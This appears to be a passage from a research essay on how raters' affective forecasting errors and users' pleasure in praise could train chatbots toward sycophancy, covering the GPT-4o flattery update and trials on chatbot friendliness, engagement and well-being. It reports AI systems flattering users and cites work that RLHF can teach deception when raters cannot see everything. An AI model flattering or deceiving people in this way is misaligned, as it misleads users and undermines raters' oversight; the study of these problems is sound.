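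They trace this partly to attention, since people preparing to raise a problem think about what could go wrong, much as football fans predicting their feelings think only about the game. People also fail to foresee that the other person will usually want to protect the relationship and respond accordingly. A chatbot has no such relationship with its user, so the user may have less reason to take its criticism well. Raters who expect frank replies to be received badly could therefore be more accurate than people who expect a difficult conversation with a friend to go badly.

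Le and Chopik (2025), in *Harnessing the benefits of honesty*, also argue that telling people you dislike their gift or their cooking can harm a relationship for no good reason. The experiments by Abi-Esber and colleagues deliberately excluded such cases and included only problems that the other person didn't know about and would benefit from fixing. A rater who prefers a kind comment about a finished birthday cake may not be making an error.

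### Could overestimated hurt teach a chatbot to flatter?

As the job application example suggests, raters who overestimate how much criticism will hurt, or underestimate how much it will help, could train a chatbot to be too soft. There is some evidence that people avoid being frank when they expect a bad reaction. In a pilot study by Dungan and Epley, 167 people thought about an unresolved issue with someone in their lives. The worse the reaction they expected, the less willing they were to bring it up, even after accounting for how serious the issue was. But these people were deciding whether to speak up themselves, while a rater only has to approve of a chatbot speaking frankly.

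That difference could make raters more accurate, because they won't face any awkwardness when the chatbot criticises someone's essay. When Abi-Esber and colleagues asked participants to imagine someone else giving the feedback, participants better recognised how much the receiver wanted it. Asking them to take the receiver's perspective worked better still. Observers may also think well of honesty. In *Selective (dis)honesty*, participants judged several people who had given feedback and trusted the one who was honest with everybody more than the one who was overly positive with everybody.

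Raters could also favour flattery without mispredicting anything. *I Like the Food You Made!* reports that people are most likely to give overly positive feedback to someone who wants to excel at a task and handles failure badly. If honest feedback really would hurt such a person more, the people who flatter them are predicting correctly and choosing to be kind.

Praise is also pleasant, so a user who gives a thumbs-up to a compliment may be reporting the pleasure they feel as they read it. Other raters may believe a false claim, as the customer with the 8K television did, or fail to notice that the chatbot left something out. Liang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that RLHF can teach a system to deceive when raters can't observe everything it does.

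Raters might prefer flattery because they overestimate how much criticism will hurt, or because praise is pleasant to receive. The first explanation is plausible for a hired rater who judges whether a stranger can bear to hear that her poem is dull, because he has to predict her whole reaction. The poet has already read the criticism when she rates it, so she feels the first sting rather than predicting it. She can still overestimate how long it will last, or fail to see that the criticism will improve her next poem, but the pleasure of being praised is the simpler explanation for users' ratings.

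### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users, whose own ratings had helped train it. OpenAI's first statement, which Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, described the replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous". In a longer account, OpenAI explained that it combines several reward signals and that one of them, its primary reward signal, had been limiting sycophancy. The update added users' ratings and changed how the chatbot used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary signal's influence.

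Suppose, for example, that a flattering reply scores 1 point less than a frank one on the primary signal but 2 points more on users' ratings. If the ratings have a weight of 0.2, the flattering reply's total is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 points lower. If their weight rises to 0.6, its total is 0.2 points higher. The ratings are equally biased in both cases, but training favours flattery only when their weight exceeds 0.5. A bias towards pleasant replies can therefore exist in the data for a long time before anyone sees its effect.

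OpenAI's tests before the launch had much the same weakness as its training signal. The company gave the new version to a small number of users and got good results on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their side-by-side preferences between versions, and how much they used it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because users seemed to like the update. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user tests look good.

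Within two days of the launch, OpenAI had seen the problem in early usage, user feedback and internal signals, and had changed the chatbot's standing instructions. The problem would probably have taken longer to surface if users had needed weeks to tell that flattery was bad for them. Perhaps a single compliment is pleasant, but the tenth in a row sounds false. That would fit *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, where OpenAI admitted that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A thumbs-up for one reply doesn't record how the user will feel after a week of similar replies.

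Withdrawing one update didn't end the wider problem. The public reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested in 2026 still often gave higher scores to answers that agreed with a user's mistake. But the prompts were factual questions, where a correction should hurt little, so overestimating that hurt is not the most likely cause there.

An experiment could separate the explanations. People would submit their own writing, such as a job application, and receive either a frank or a flattering reply. Hired raters would see the same replies and predict how each writer would feel and how useful the reply would be. The writers would then report both. Researchers could train one reward model on the raters' predictions and another on the writers' reports, and compare how much each rewarded flattery. If the model trained on predictions rewarded it more, the raters' forecasting errors would be part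 of the cause. If both rewarded it equally, the writers probably just enjoyed the praise, and better forecasts by the raters wouldn't make the chatbot franker.

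## Do good first impressions of an AI system last?

Researchers have begun to measure how people's feelings about a chatbot change over time. They have people talk to the same chatbot for days or weeks, or question them again some weeks after a single conversation.

People who come to enjoy a chatbot less show durability bias only if they expected their enjoyment to last longer than it did, and most of these trials don't report what users expected. But a company that trains on first-day ratings is using them as a forecast of later enjoyment, so fading appeal can mislead training even when users knew the novelty would wear off.

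### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking an experience (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the drive to seek or continue it). The two usually go together, but people sometimes keep seeking something they enjoy less and less. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether this happens with chatbots that try to befriend their users. They adjusted the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B to vary its friendliness from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (its usual behavior) to +1 (claiming feelings and experiences of its own, and showing an interest in the relationship).

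They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five levels of friendliness, and to either personal and emotional topics or British politics. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. After each conversation, they rated how engaging and likeable it was from 0 to 100. Here, "friendly" covers the levels above 0 and "cold" those below:

| Lead in the ratings, in points | First session | Twentieth session |
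|---|---|---|
| Friendly over cold, engaging | 11 | 4 |
| Emotional over political topics, engaging | 2.6 | −1.6 |
| Emotional over political topics, likeable | 3.9 | 0.1 |

The last two figures for the twentieth session follow from the fitted trends. For example, the emotional topics' lead in engagement was 2.6 points in the first session and shrank by 0.22 points per session, which gives 2.6 − 19 · 0.22, or about −1.6, in the twentieth. The friendly versions' lead shrank because their ratings fell by 0.17 points per session while those of the cold versions rose by 0.19.

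A reward based on engagement would have favoured the friendly versions whether it was measured on the first day or in the twentieth session, but their lead was more than two and a half times as large on the first day. This difference matters when a designer weighs engagement against something else. If a colder version gave more accurate answers, and the designer valued this at 6 points, the friendly version would win by 5 points on the first day but lose by 2 in the twentieth session. For topics, the order itself changed. Emotional conversations were more engaging at first, but their lead had disappeared by about the thirteenth session, so a chatbot rewarded for first-day engagement could learn to steer users towards topics they would later find less engaging.

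Helpfulness ratings were steadier. They showed no reliable trend over the month, and the friendly and cold versions scored almost the same. Asking about helpfulness on the first day would therefore have predicted the later ratings better than asking about engagement.

Participants kept wanting the AI even as their liking for it faded. Their weekly ratings of how sad they felt when conversations ended were 6 points higher with the friendly versions. Across all versions, these ratings rose by about 2 points per week, mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose access. The friendly versions also raised people's intention to seek AI companionship in the future by 6 points.

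Kirk and colleagues classified 23 percent of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. Random variation in the ratings would put some people in that group anyway, so comparing the chatbot's versions is more informative. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who got a friendly version instead of a cold one. After the month, the friendly and cold groups did not differ detectably in emotional or social health.

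A company that distrusts ratings might reward return visits instead, but people also return to things they want without much liking them. The link Han and colleagues found between giving hearts and still being active in the second week is ambiguous for the same reason. Engagement and attachment both peaked at a friendliness of about +0.5, and Kirk and colleagues placed the median model released in 2025 at 0.28. Training on either signal would probably have made a typical chatbot friendlier, up to about that peak.

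### When the appeal holds

In a three-week trial, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) found little sign that an AI's compliments come to sound false with repetition (*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*). They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters. The researchers chose topics where agreement could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

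Throughout the three weeks, people felt more understood by the sycophantic version of the chatbot than by the neutral one, found it more helpful and felt better after talking to it. Their sense of being understood also grew over that time, and faster than with the neutral version, although the chatbot remembered nothing from earlier conversations. Other ratings stayed level or declined slightly.

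People who used the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with their real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people who used the neutral one. They spent no less time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues think the chatbot raised people's expectations of human company, since they felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives. The difference is small, the researchers had planned to treat this measure as exploratory, and the effect might be smaller for conversations about ordinary topics.

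A reward built on ratings from either the first day or after the twelfth conversation would have favoured the sycophantic version. Asking later doesn't help if the question is still about the conversation, because the drawbacks were in the rest of the person's life. Letting people choose doesn't help either. When 500 others tried all three versions, 54.6 percent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, not that its advice was more useful.

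Appeal also grew in a trial at Google DeepMind. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 992 people who talked with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on five consecutive days. One version had no information about the user, another received summaries of earlier conversations, and a third received a profile based on a questionnaire. In all three groups, ratings of closeness to the chatbot rose by about 0.15 points per session and ratings of its usefulness by 0.14. First-day ratings were therefore too low by about the same amount for each version, and such an error cancels out when a reward model compares the versions.

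After the first session, willingness to follow the advice was 0.34 points lower with the version that used summaries, and 0.39 points lower with the version that used profiles, than with the version that had no information about the user. Willingness then rose in every group. It rose fastest with the profile version, where the gap had roughly halved by the fifth day. A reward based on willingness on the first day would therefore have favoured the impersonal version over the profile version by about twice as much as one based on the fifth day.

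Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people find it intrusive when a chatbot seems to know them too soon. But there were no earlier conversations to summarise in the first session, so the instruction to personalise must explain at least that group's reluctance. The analysis also excluded the tenth of participants who dropped out, some of whom may have liked the chatbot less and less.

Participants' sense of being understood fell by 1.7 points out of 100 per week in the study by Kirk and colleagues but rose in the one by Ibrahim and colleagues. The two studies used different models, and half of Kirk's participants were discussing politics, which may explain the difference. The DeepMind trial lasted five days, less than the first week of Kirk's study, so its results are compatible with a later decline. The appeal of friendliness may fade faster than the appeal of agreement, but no trial has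 compared the two directly.

### Weeks and months later

Ratings of a conversation can stay high even if its advice doesn't help the user. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, tested this at the UK AI Security Institute with 2,302 British adults. Each person talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. A randomly chosen control group discussed hobbies, and the others discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. Participants filled in questionnaires on mood and well-being before the conversation and right after it, and about 95 percent took part again two to three weeks later.

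By the follow-up, 75.6 percent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5 percent of those who had discussed hobbies. Right after the conversation, the advice group scored 0.09 points lower than the hobby group on a combined measure of ten questionnaires. At the follow-up, the advice group scored 0.02 points lower, with a 95 percent interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. The two groups also gave similar answers when asked whether the advice they followed had made them feel better.

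A reward based on how people felt at the end of a conversation would have favoured chatting about hobbies over helping with problems. Two or three weeks later, the two groups did not differ, so first impressions had underrated the less pleasant conversations. The study can't show whether either kind of conversation was better than none, because everyone talked to a chatbot. Participants who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but this was equally true in the hobby group, and people who are ready to change may both follow advice and feel better for other reasons.

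Personalisation did somewhat better here than in the DeepMind trial's first session. When GPT-4o had users' personal details, 77.7 percent of users followed its advice, compared with 73.6 percent when it didn't. Well-being at the follow-up was also 0.05 points higher with personalisation, but still no higher than in the hobby group.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, measured loneliness instead of satisfaction. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or any topic they liked. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 4.4 with text, so a reward for time spent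 would have favoured the expressive voice.

After four weeks, the benefit of voice over text was much less clear. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, people who used the neutral voice scored 0.04 points better than those who used text, and people who used the expressive voice scored 0.03 points better. Both figures adjust for time spent, which the voices affected, so they don't measure the full effect of which version people got. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole study, but the season could explain this, since every group used a chatbot. Heavier users ended up lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, but people chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused some of the heavy use.

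Personal topics left people 0.03 points lonelier than topics of their own choice. Kirk and colleagues found that a month of emotional conversations left people's emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than a month of political ones. Both effects are tiny, but they are in the same direction. In Kirk's trial, people found the emotional topics more engaging on the first day.

Year-long studies have so far only observed people, not assigned them to use a chatbot. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. It found that lonely people were more likely to turn to chatbots for company and that those who did so tended to become lonelier, as Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), sustained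 companionship predicted lower well-being among users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters. Of the 1,182 users in the first survey, 439 answered the second about a year later. The researchers corrected for this dropout statistically, but such corrections depend on assumptions about why people left.

Companies rarely get even this much information about their own users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Anthropic's analysis of conversations with its chatbot Claude, points out that someone may act on Claude's guidance, regret it and never return to say so. If that person gave a thumbs-up at the time, the rating stays in the data.

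### What people expected

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, did collect forecasts. In one experiment, people predicted how lonely and disconnected they would feel after 15 minutes of an activity, then did it and reported how they felt. The researchers told some of those who talked to a chatbot that it was a person, and analysed only the ones who believed it. Higher numbers mean lonelier, on a 100-point scale:

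| Activity | Expected | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot (54 people) | 43.6 | 34.5 |
| Talking to a chatbot posing as a person (32) | 37.7 | 25.6 |
| Talking to a person (46) | 36.3 | 32.9 |
| Watching YouTube (37) | 45.1 | 36.8 |
| Doing nothing (58) | 61.2 | 63.7 |

People underestimated how much the chatbot would help by about 9 points. They were wrong by almost as much about YouTube, so the error may have little to do with AI. Still, it distorted their comparison of the chatbot with human company. They expected the chatbot to leave them 7 points lonelier than talking to a person would, but the actual difference was under 2 points. A reward based on forecasts from people who had not yet tried the chatbot would have undervalued it, while a rating at the end of the conversation would have captured the relief they felt.

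The researchers excluded about half of the people they recruited, mostly for misremembering the questions, but the results held when they included those people.

A second experiment lasted a week and used a chatbot based on GPT-4. After seeing a description and a screenshot, 246 people predicted how lonely they would feel before and after each of seven daily conversations. Another 314 had the conversations, and 362 only reported their loneliness once a day. Relief from loneliness was greatest on the first day and then held steady for the other six. De Freitas and colleagues had reason to think it might fade, because participants in an earlier study had found a simpler chatbot less enjoyable and more predictable over time.

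The conversations lowered loneliness by 5.9 points on average, and the forecasters had expected 4.4. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that people underestimated the benefit (p = 0.003), but that test treats seven answers from one person as if they came from seven people. When they used a model that accounted for the repeated answers, p was 0.17, so the week-long study is only weak evidence of an underestimate.

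The study is more informative about durability bias, because people forecast each day separately. The relief they predicted shrank over the week at about the same rate as the relief others reported, so they did not expect it to last longer than it did. A reward based on the first day would have favoured the companion and somewhat exaggerated its usual effect. The relief from each conversation also seems to have worn off by the next day. Companion users averaged 36.6 on the loneliness scale before their daily conversation, while people without a chatbot averaged 37.1, 35.0 and 33.1 on the second, third and fifth days.

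Other evidence that people expect too little of AI support is less direct. Across six studies with 3,341 participants, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) found that people felt that AI showed more empathy than they had expected. These impressions are weaker evidence than forecasts recorded beforehand, because people misremember their predictions, as the football fans studied by Meyvis and colleagues did.

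A choice can also serve as a rough forecast of which option will feel better. In two experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people chose between an AI and a human listener, and the researchers then randomly assigned them one for a five-minute conversation. People who got the listener they had chosen enjoyed the conversation more and felt more empathy, by about 0.2 on a standardised scale, though the size of the advantage varied with the listener they got. People may have partly foreseen which listener they would prefer, but those who got the other one may also have been disappointed not to get their choice.

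Chatbots can change what people expect of each other. In another study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 592 people discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic or neutral chatbot, then predicted how a conversation about it with a friend, partner or relative would go. After the sycophantic chatbot, they expected to need slightly more effort to make themselves understood, but the researchers didn't check whether they did. Dungan and Epley found that people already expect difficult conversations to go worse than they do, so a chatbot that adds to this pessimism could discourage people from having conversations that would have gone well.

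None of these trials asked people who had just enjoyed a first conversation how they would feel about the same chatbot a month later. Kirk's design could test this with one more question after the first session, asking participants to predict their rating in the twentieth. If they predicted that the friendly versions would still be 11 points ahead, they would have overestimated the lasting difference by 7 points, which would be durability bias. If they predicted a lead of about 4 points, they would have foreseen the decline, and their predictions would be a better training signal than their first-day ratings.

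## Can raters be asked in ways that reduce the error?

Psychologists have tried to improve affective forecasts by changing only the question people answer or the information they see. Asking a clearer question is the easiest remedy, and it removed about two-thirds of the overestimate in Levine and colleagues' exam study. A company could first ask raters how a user will feel about being criticised and how often she will think about it, and then ask how good her week will be. The other remedies are meant to improve the forecast itself.

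### Thinking about adaptation

The football fans' diary, which Wilson and Gilbert describe as a partial correction for focalism, seems to work less well for disability and illness. Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson (2005) compared exercises meant to widen people's focus with exercises that drew attention to adaptation. Walsh and Ayton (2009) report in *My Imagination Versus Your Feelings* that only thinking about adaptation clearly reduced the bias. After people recalled an upsetting event from their past and considered how their feelings about it had changed, they rated quality of life with paraplegia higher.

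The results probably differ because a football game leaves the rest of the week unchanged, while paraplegia affects most of what a person does. Someone who tries to widen her focus by picturing cooking, shopping and commuting may mostly picture how much harder paraplegia would make them. If so, the diary works better for passing events and the adaptation exercise for lasting ones.

Reward models learn from choices, so it matters whether the adaptation exercise changes choices as well as ratings, and the evidence on this is mixed. In *The impact of considering adaptation in health state valuation*, Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel (2005) asked 359 people to weigh saving the lives of people with paraplegia against saving healthy people. Those who did the exercise valued the lives of people with paraplegia more highly, whether the paraplegia was long-standing (p = 0.03) or new (p = 0.05).

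Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2005) tested the exercise in a larger experiment with 1,117 people and detected no effect (*Considering Adaptation in Preference Elicitations*). Participants valued four conditions, including paraplegia and severe pain, by saying how many years of life they would give up, or what risk of death they would take, to avoid them. The researchers suspect that thinking about adaptation changes people's beliefs about how an illness feels, but not how much they would sacrifice to avoid it.

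A rater could therefore accept that criticism stops hurting quickly and still pick the empty compliment. To avoid this, raters could give separate numbers for the predicted hurt and the predicted usefulness, and engineers could combine them. In the earlier example of Ruth's job application, if the exercise halved the predicted hurt from 6 to 3, the criticism would be worth 4 − 3 = +1 instead of −2, and the probability of preferring it to the compliment would rise from 12 to 73 percent.

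The exercise could also make raters expect too much adaptation. *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* cites a study in which patients expected their quality of life to improve more than their later ratings showed. The patients may have been too hopeful, or they may have come to use the scale differently, so that a 7 no longer meant what it used to. Some people never fully adapt to a disability, and a general reminder that feelings fade would make raters underestimate those people's distress.

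AI raters could do the exercise in a few minutes at the start of a shift. Each rater would recall a disappointment and write down how it felt on the first day and a month later. It is unclear whether the effect would last through a few hundred answers, or whether people remember their past feelings well enough to learn the right lesson from the exercise.

### Using another person's report

Surrogation means predicting one's feelings from another person's report of the same experience, rather than imagining the experience. Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues (2009) tested it in *The surprising power of neighborly advice* by having female students predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. According to Time, some saw the man's photograph and a profile with details such as his height, home town and favourite film. Others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed a date with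 him, on a scale from 1 to 100. Those who saw only the rating predicted their own enjoyment more accurately. The sample was small, at 25 women.

The second experiment, with 88 students, is closer to what AI raters do. The students predicted how they would feel after a peer criticised their personality. Some read the full criticism, and others learned only how a stranger had felt on receiving it. Those who learned only the stranger's reaction predicted more accurately. A contractor who judges a frank answer uses the less accurate method, reading the text and imagining the reaction.

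Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) reports a 30 to 60 percent improvement from surrogation. But participants in both experiments expected the profile or the written criticism to be more useful than a stranger's report. Even after their dates, the women said they would prefer the profile and photograph next time. In the Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?*, Gilbert attributes this preference to a mistaken belief that people are very different from one another.

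A simple model shows how different people would have to be for imagination to win. Suppose feelings about an event vary from person to person with variance V, and a forecaster uses the average report of n randomly chosen people. The expected squared error for a new person is

V + V/n

Suppose imagination is accurate about that person except for an overestimate of b points, so its squared error is b². Reports are then more accurate when b² exceeds V + V/n. If the standard deviation between people is 2 points, V is 4, and a single report is more accurate when b is above 2.8. With ten reports, the threshold falls to 2.1. More reports can never bring the squared error below V, because they contain no information about how this person differs from the rest.

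If Ruth is gloomier than average by the same amount whatever she reads, the difference cancels out when answers are compared. Her difference from the average does affect the comparison if she takes criticism worse than most people but enjoys praise as much as they do.

### Why people discount the report

A rater normally has to read the answer, so a realistic test gives people a description of the event along with the report. Walsh and Ayton asked 591 people, nearly all of them students, to imagine developing kidney disease and to predict their happiness a year later. Ten real patients had reported an average of 6.5 on a scale from 1 to 9. The students' predictions depended on what they had read:

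| Information | Predicted happiness | Gap from patients' report |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the disease and dialysis | 3.83 | 2.67 |
| Description and patients' average | 4.36 | 2.14 |
| Patients' average only | 5.69 | 0.81 |

Showing people the patients' average instead of the description closed 70 percent of the gap, but showing them both closed only 20 percent. The students did not have kidney disease, so the comparison assumes that they would feel much as the patients did if they developed it.

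Walsh and Ayton then tested several possible reasons for the discounting. To rule out earlier knowledge of the disease, they invented one called piciloma, which causes occasional headaches and shivers. They told some people that patients' average happiness was 3, and others that it was 7. Predictions in the two groups differed by 1.90 points, roughly half of the four-point difference in the reports, when people knew nothing else about the illness. They differed by only 0.83 points, roughly a fifth, when people also read a description that gave them something to imagine.

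Raising the number of patients in the average from ten to 1,000 made no detectable difference, though people might reasonably distrust an average of ten. A longer answer scale didn't help either. People also didn't use the report more when they predicted the happiness of a partner or someone else close to them instead of their own. Walsh and Ayton didn't test predictions about strangers, the kind hired raters make.

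People also follow reports that are wrong. When Walsh and Ayton told people that kidney patients averaged 2.5, a made-up figure, predictions fell below those of people who had read only the description. Old or unrepresentative reports could therefore make raters less accurate.

Reports of other people's feelings can also change choices. In *Sick but satisfied*, people chose between a longer life in poor health and a shorter one in full health. More people chose the longer life when the description said that the person in poor health was satisfied with their health or life. Fewer did when it said that the person had low satisfaction with their health, except in a scenario with extreme pain, where people may have already assumed low satisfaction.

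Raters judging a frank answer could be shown a note about how other users felt after similar criticism, for example that 40 of them rated their mood a week later at an average of 6.8 out of 10. Someone would have to collect these reports first, but they could be reused for many similar answers. Raters who also read the answer would probably give the note too little weight. Hiding the answer would make them rely on the note more, but then they would have nothing to add to it.

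### Answers side by side

In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) distinguish joint evaluation, in which people compare several options at once, from separate evaluation, in which they judge an option in isolation. OpenAI's contractors evaluated answers jointly, because they ranked several for each prompt. Users usually see only one answer, so they evaluate it separately.

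Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, argue that this mismatch produces errors. People who compare options overestimate how much the difference between them will matter to someone who experiences only one. The researchers asked 249 students to imagine selling a book of their own poems on campus. One group compared four possible sales figures and predicted their happiness at each, from 1 to 9. Each of the other students considered only one figure:

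| Copies sold | Predicted when comparing | Predicted for one figure alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Students who compared the figures expected selling 240 copies to feel 5.2 points better than selling 80. Among students who considered only one figure, the gap between predictions was just 0.7 points. Hsee and Zhang argue that people judging one option can tell whether it is good or bad, but not how good. They can recognize a difference in kind, such as selling some copies instead of none, without a comparison, but they notice a difference of degree, such as selling 240 instead of 80, only when they see both numbers.

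The poem sales in that study were hypothetical, but another study measured real feelings. Hsee and Zhang asked 55 students in China to choose whether other students would recall a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram chocolate or recall a success while eating a 5-gram one. They told the choosers to make the other students as happy as possible, and said that those students would never know about the alternative. Sixty-five percent chose the failure with the large chocolate. On a scale from −4 to +4, students who received that combination rated their experience at −0.71, while those who received the success with the small chocolate rated theirs at +2.41.

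The students who chose had correctly predicted that recalling a success would feel better than recalling a failure. But they expected the larger chocolate to give 2.2 points more pleasure than the smaller one, and size made no detectable difference to actual pleasure. In another group, 66 percent predicted that the failure with the large chocolate would make people happier, so wanting to give people more chocolate for its own sake doesn't explain the choice.

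The same experiment suggests that asking raters about one option without showing them the alternative might reduce the error. Just before they began, students who knew about only one combination predicted how they would feel. Their predictions averaged −0.65 for the failure and +2.52 for the success, almost exactly what they later reported. Making these predictions may have influenced their reports, but students without an alternative to compare clearly saw which experience would be unpleasant.

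*Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes* (Anvari, Olsen and colleagues, 2021) repeated two of Hsee and Zhang's studies with 824 people online, with mixed results. The poem study gave the same result as the original. In the other study, people processed lists of pleasant or unpleasant words. The original found that reading 25 unpleasant words felt no worse than reading 10, although people who compared the lists expected it to. The replication did not consistently find such overestimates. It also didn't include the chocolate study, which is the closest to an AI rater's task.

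### What comparison does to a reward

Suppose Ruth asks how to prepare for a job interview. Answer A is friendly and gives four tips. Answer B is curt and gives twelve. Either list looks reasonably full when read alone, so the extra tips in B raise her happiness by only 0.3 points, while the curt tone lowers it by 2. She would be 1.7 points happier with A. A rater who sees both answers also subtracts 2 points for the tone, but expects the eight extra tips to add 3, and so rates B 1 point higher. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this rater picks B 73 percent of the time, while a rater who predicted Ruth's feelings correctly would pick it 15 percent of the time.

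A reward model trained on many such comparisons would learn to overrate length, detail and any other quality that varies by degree. Language models used as raters may have the same problem, since those Marks and Vollberg tested distinguished amounts of money much more sharply when rating the amounts together rather than separately.

People usually defend comparisons as more consistent than single scores, because one rater may give a 7 to an answer that another would give a 5. Suppose a score is the sum of the answer's quality, the rater's leniency and random noise, with leniency and noise each having a variance of 1. If two raters each score one answer, the difference between their scores has a variance of 4. If one rater judges both answers, leniency cancels and the variance is 2. Under these assumptions, a company needs twice as many scores to measure the difference equally precisely when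 different raters judge the two answers.

A company can make up for that noise by collecting more ratings, but distinction bias remains however many comparisons it collects, because raters share it. The company could also have the same rater score both answers on different days. This cancels any leniency that stays constant, as long as the rater has forgotten the earlier answer.

Comparison is sometimes the better method. Hsee and Zhang recommend it when people will experience the options side by side, as with a dress for a party where guests compare outfits, or when the aim is something other than a pleasant experience. An admissions officer looking for the strongest students should compare applicants. By the same reasoning, raters should compare two pieces of code or two factual answers. If one answer says that a laptop has fast charging and the other says it doesn't, a rater who sees both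 has a reason to check.

Comparison might even improve some forecasts of feelings. The women in Gilbert and colleagues' job study each imagined only one kind of rejection. If they had seen both, they might have foreseen that the two would feel different. A rater who considers a concert and a novel together may notice that the novel will last for days. Hsee and Zhang measured feelings right after short tasks, so their results don't show that separate evaluation better predicts how long feelings last.

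When the goal is a good experience with the chosen option, Hsee and Zhang advise evaluating the options as separately as possible. In their example, a salesperson has a customer listen to one set of speakers, write down his impression, leave for a cup of tea, and then hear the other set in a different room. A rating task could present one answer, ask how the user will feel, and show the alternative much later among unrelated prompts. A simpler version would keep both answers on one screen but ask for a written forecast about each before any comparison. Hsee and Zhang expect this to help less than full separation, though they didn't test the procedures against each other.

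Experienced raters may find it hard to judge an answer as a user would. Hsee and Zhang found that comparison made almost no difference when students imagined receiving a grade from A to D, because students know what each grade means without seeing the others. A contractor who has read thousands of answers may know at once that twelve tips is a lot. She would then give the answer extra credit for its length even if she saw it alone, while Ruth, who asks about interviews once a year, would hardly notice the length.

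### Which remedies are worth trying first?

This ranking is based on how strong the evidence is for each remedy and how hard each one is to use in a rating task. All the remedies except separate ratings are proposals for AI feedback, and the evidence for them comes from other settings.

| Remedy | Main evidence | Extra cost | Use with AI feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer questions | Two-thirds of the overestimate removed in an exam study | Seconds per rating | Proposal |
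| Separate ratings of feelings | Nearly exact forecasts in the chocolate study, but a mixed replication of related studies | Perhaps twice as many ratings | Thumbs-up and hearts already rate single answers, though not to avoid distinction bias |
| Other users' reports | 30 to 60 percent better forecasts from a report alone, but a fifth of the gap closed when people also read a description | Collecting the reports | Proposal |
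| Adaptation exercise | Higher ratings of life with disability, but mixed effects on choices | Minutes per shift | Proposal |
| Diary of other events | Error cut by three-fifths among 27 football fans (p = 0.10), but little help with disability | Minutes per conversation | Proposal |

The evidence for improving forecasts of real feelings is strongest for other users' reports, but they rank third because a company can't use them until it has followed up with users. They would help most with criticism and bad news, where raters' forecasts are probably least accurate. The diary comes last partly because a rater doesn't know what else is in the user's week. Football fans could list their own classes and meals, but a contractor would have to invent the details of Ruth's week.

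## Can delayed reports or a statistical correction replace forecasts?

A better question may improve a rater's forecast, but the answer is still a forecast. A company could instead ask users how they feel days or weeks later, after they have lived with the results of the advice. These delayed reports could serve as the reward or be used to correct immediate ratings, which cost much less to collect.

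### Rewarding what users report later

The company should pick conversations at random and contact those users, because users who come back to complain or say thank you aren't typical. The answers will also depend on when it asks. Suppose Ruth receives frank criticism of her job application on a Monday. On Tuesday she may still feel hurt, and a month later she may have an interview. If the company asks each user once, at a random moment in the month after the conversation, the average over many users estimates the average feeling over that month. Multiplying that average by the length of the month gives roughly the total that Kahneman and colleagues used as the value of an experience.

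Some users won't answer, and they may differ from those who do. Suppose advice A leaves half its users at 8 out of 10 and half at 4, an average of 6, while advice B leaves everyone at 6.5. If 80 percent of the contented users of A reply but only 40 percent of the discontented ones do, the reports for A average

(0.8 · 8 + 0.4 · 4) / (0.8 + 0.4) = 6.7

and A looks better than B. The company can't correct this from the replies alone, because it doesn't know how the silent users feel. It could pick some of them at random and pay them enough that nearly all of them answer.

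It is harder to credit one answer for a mood weeks later. By then Ruth's mood depends on her health, her family and dozens of other conversations. If the company assigns answers at random, these influences won't favour either answer, but they still add noise. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average difference d between two kinds of answer, the company needs about

16 · (σ/d)²

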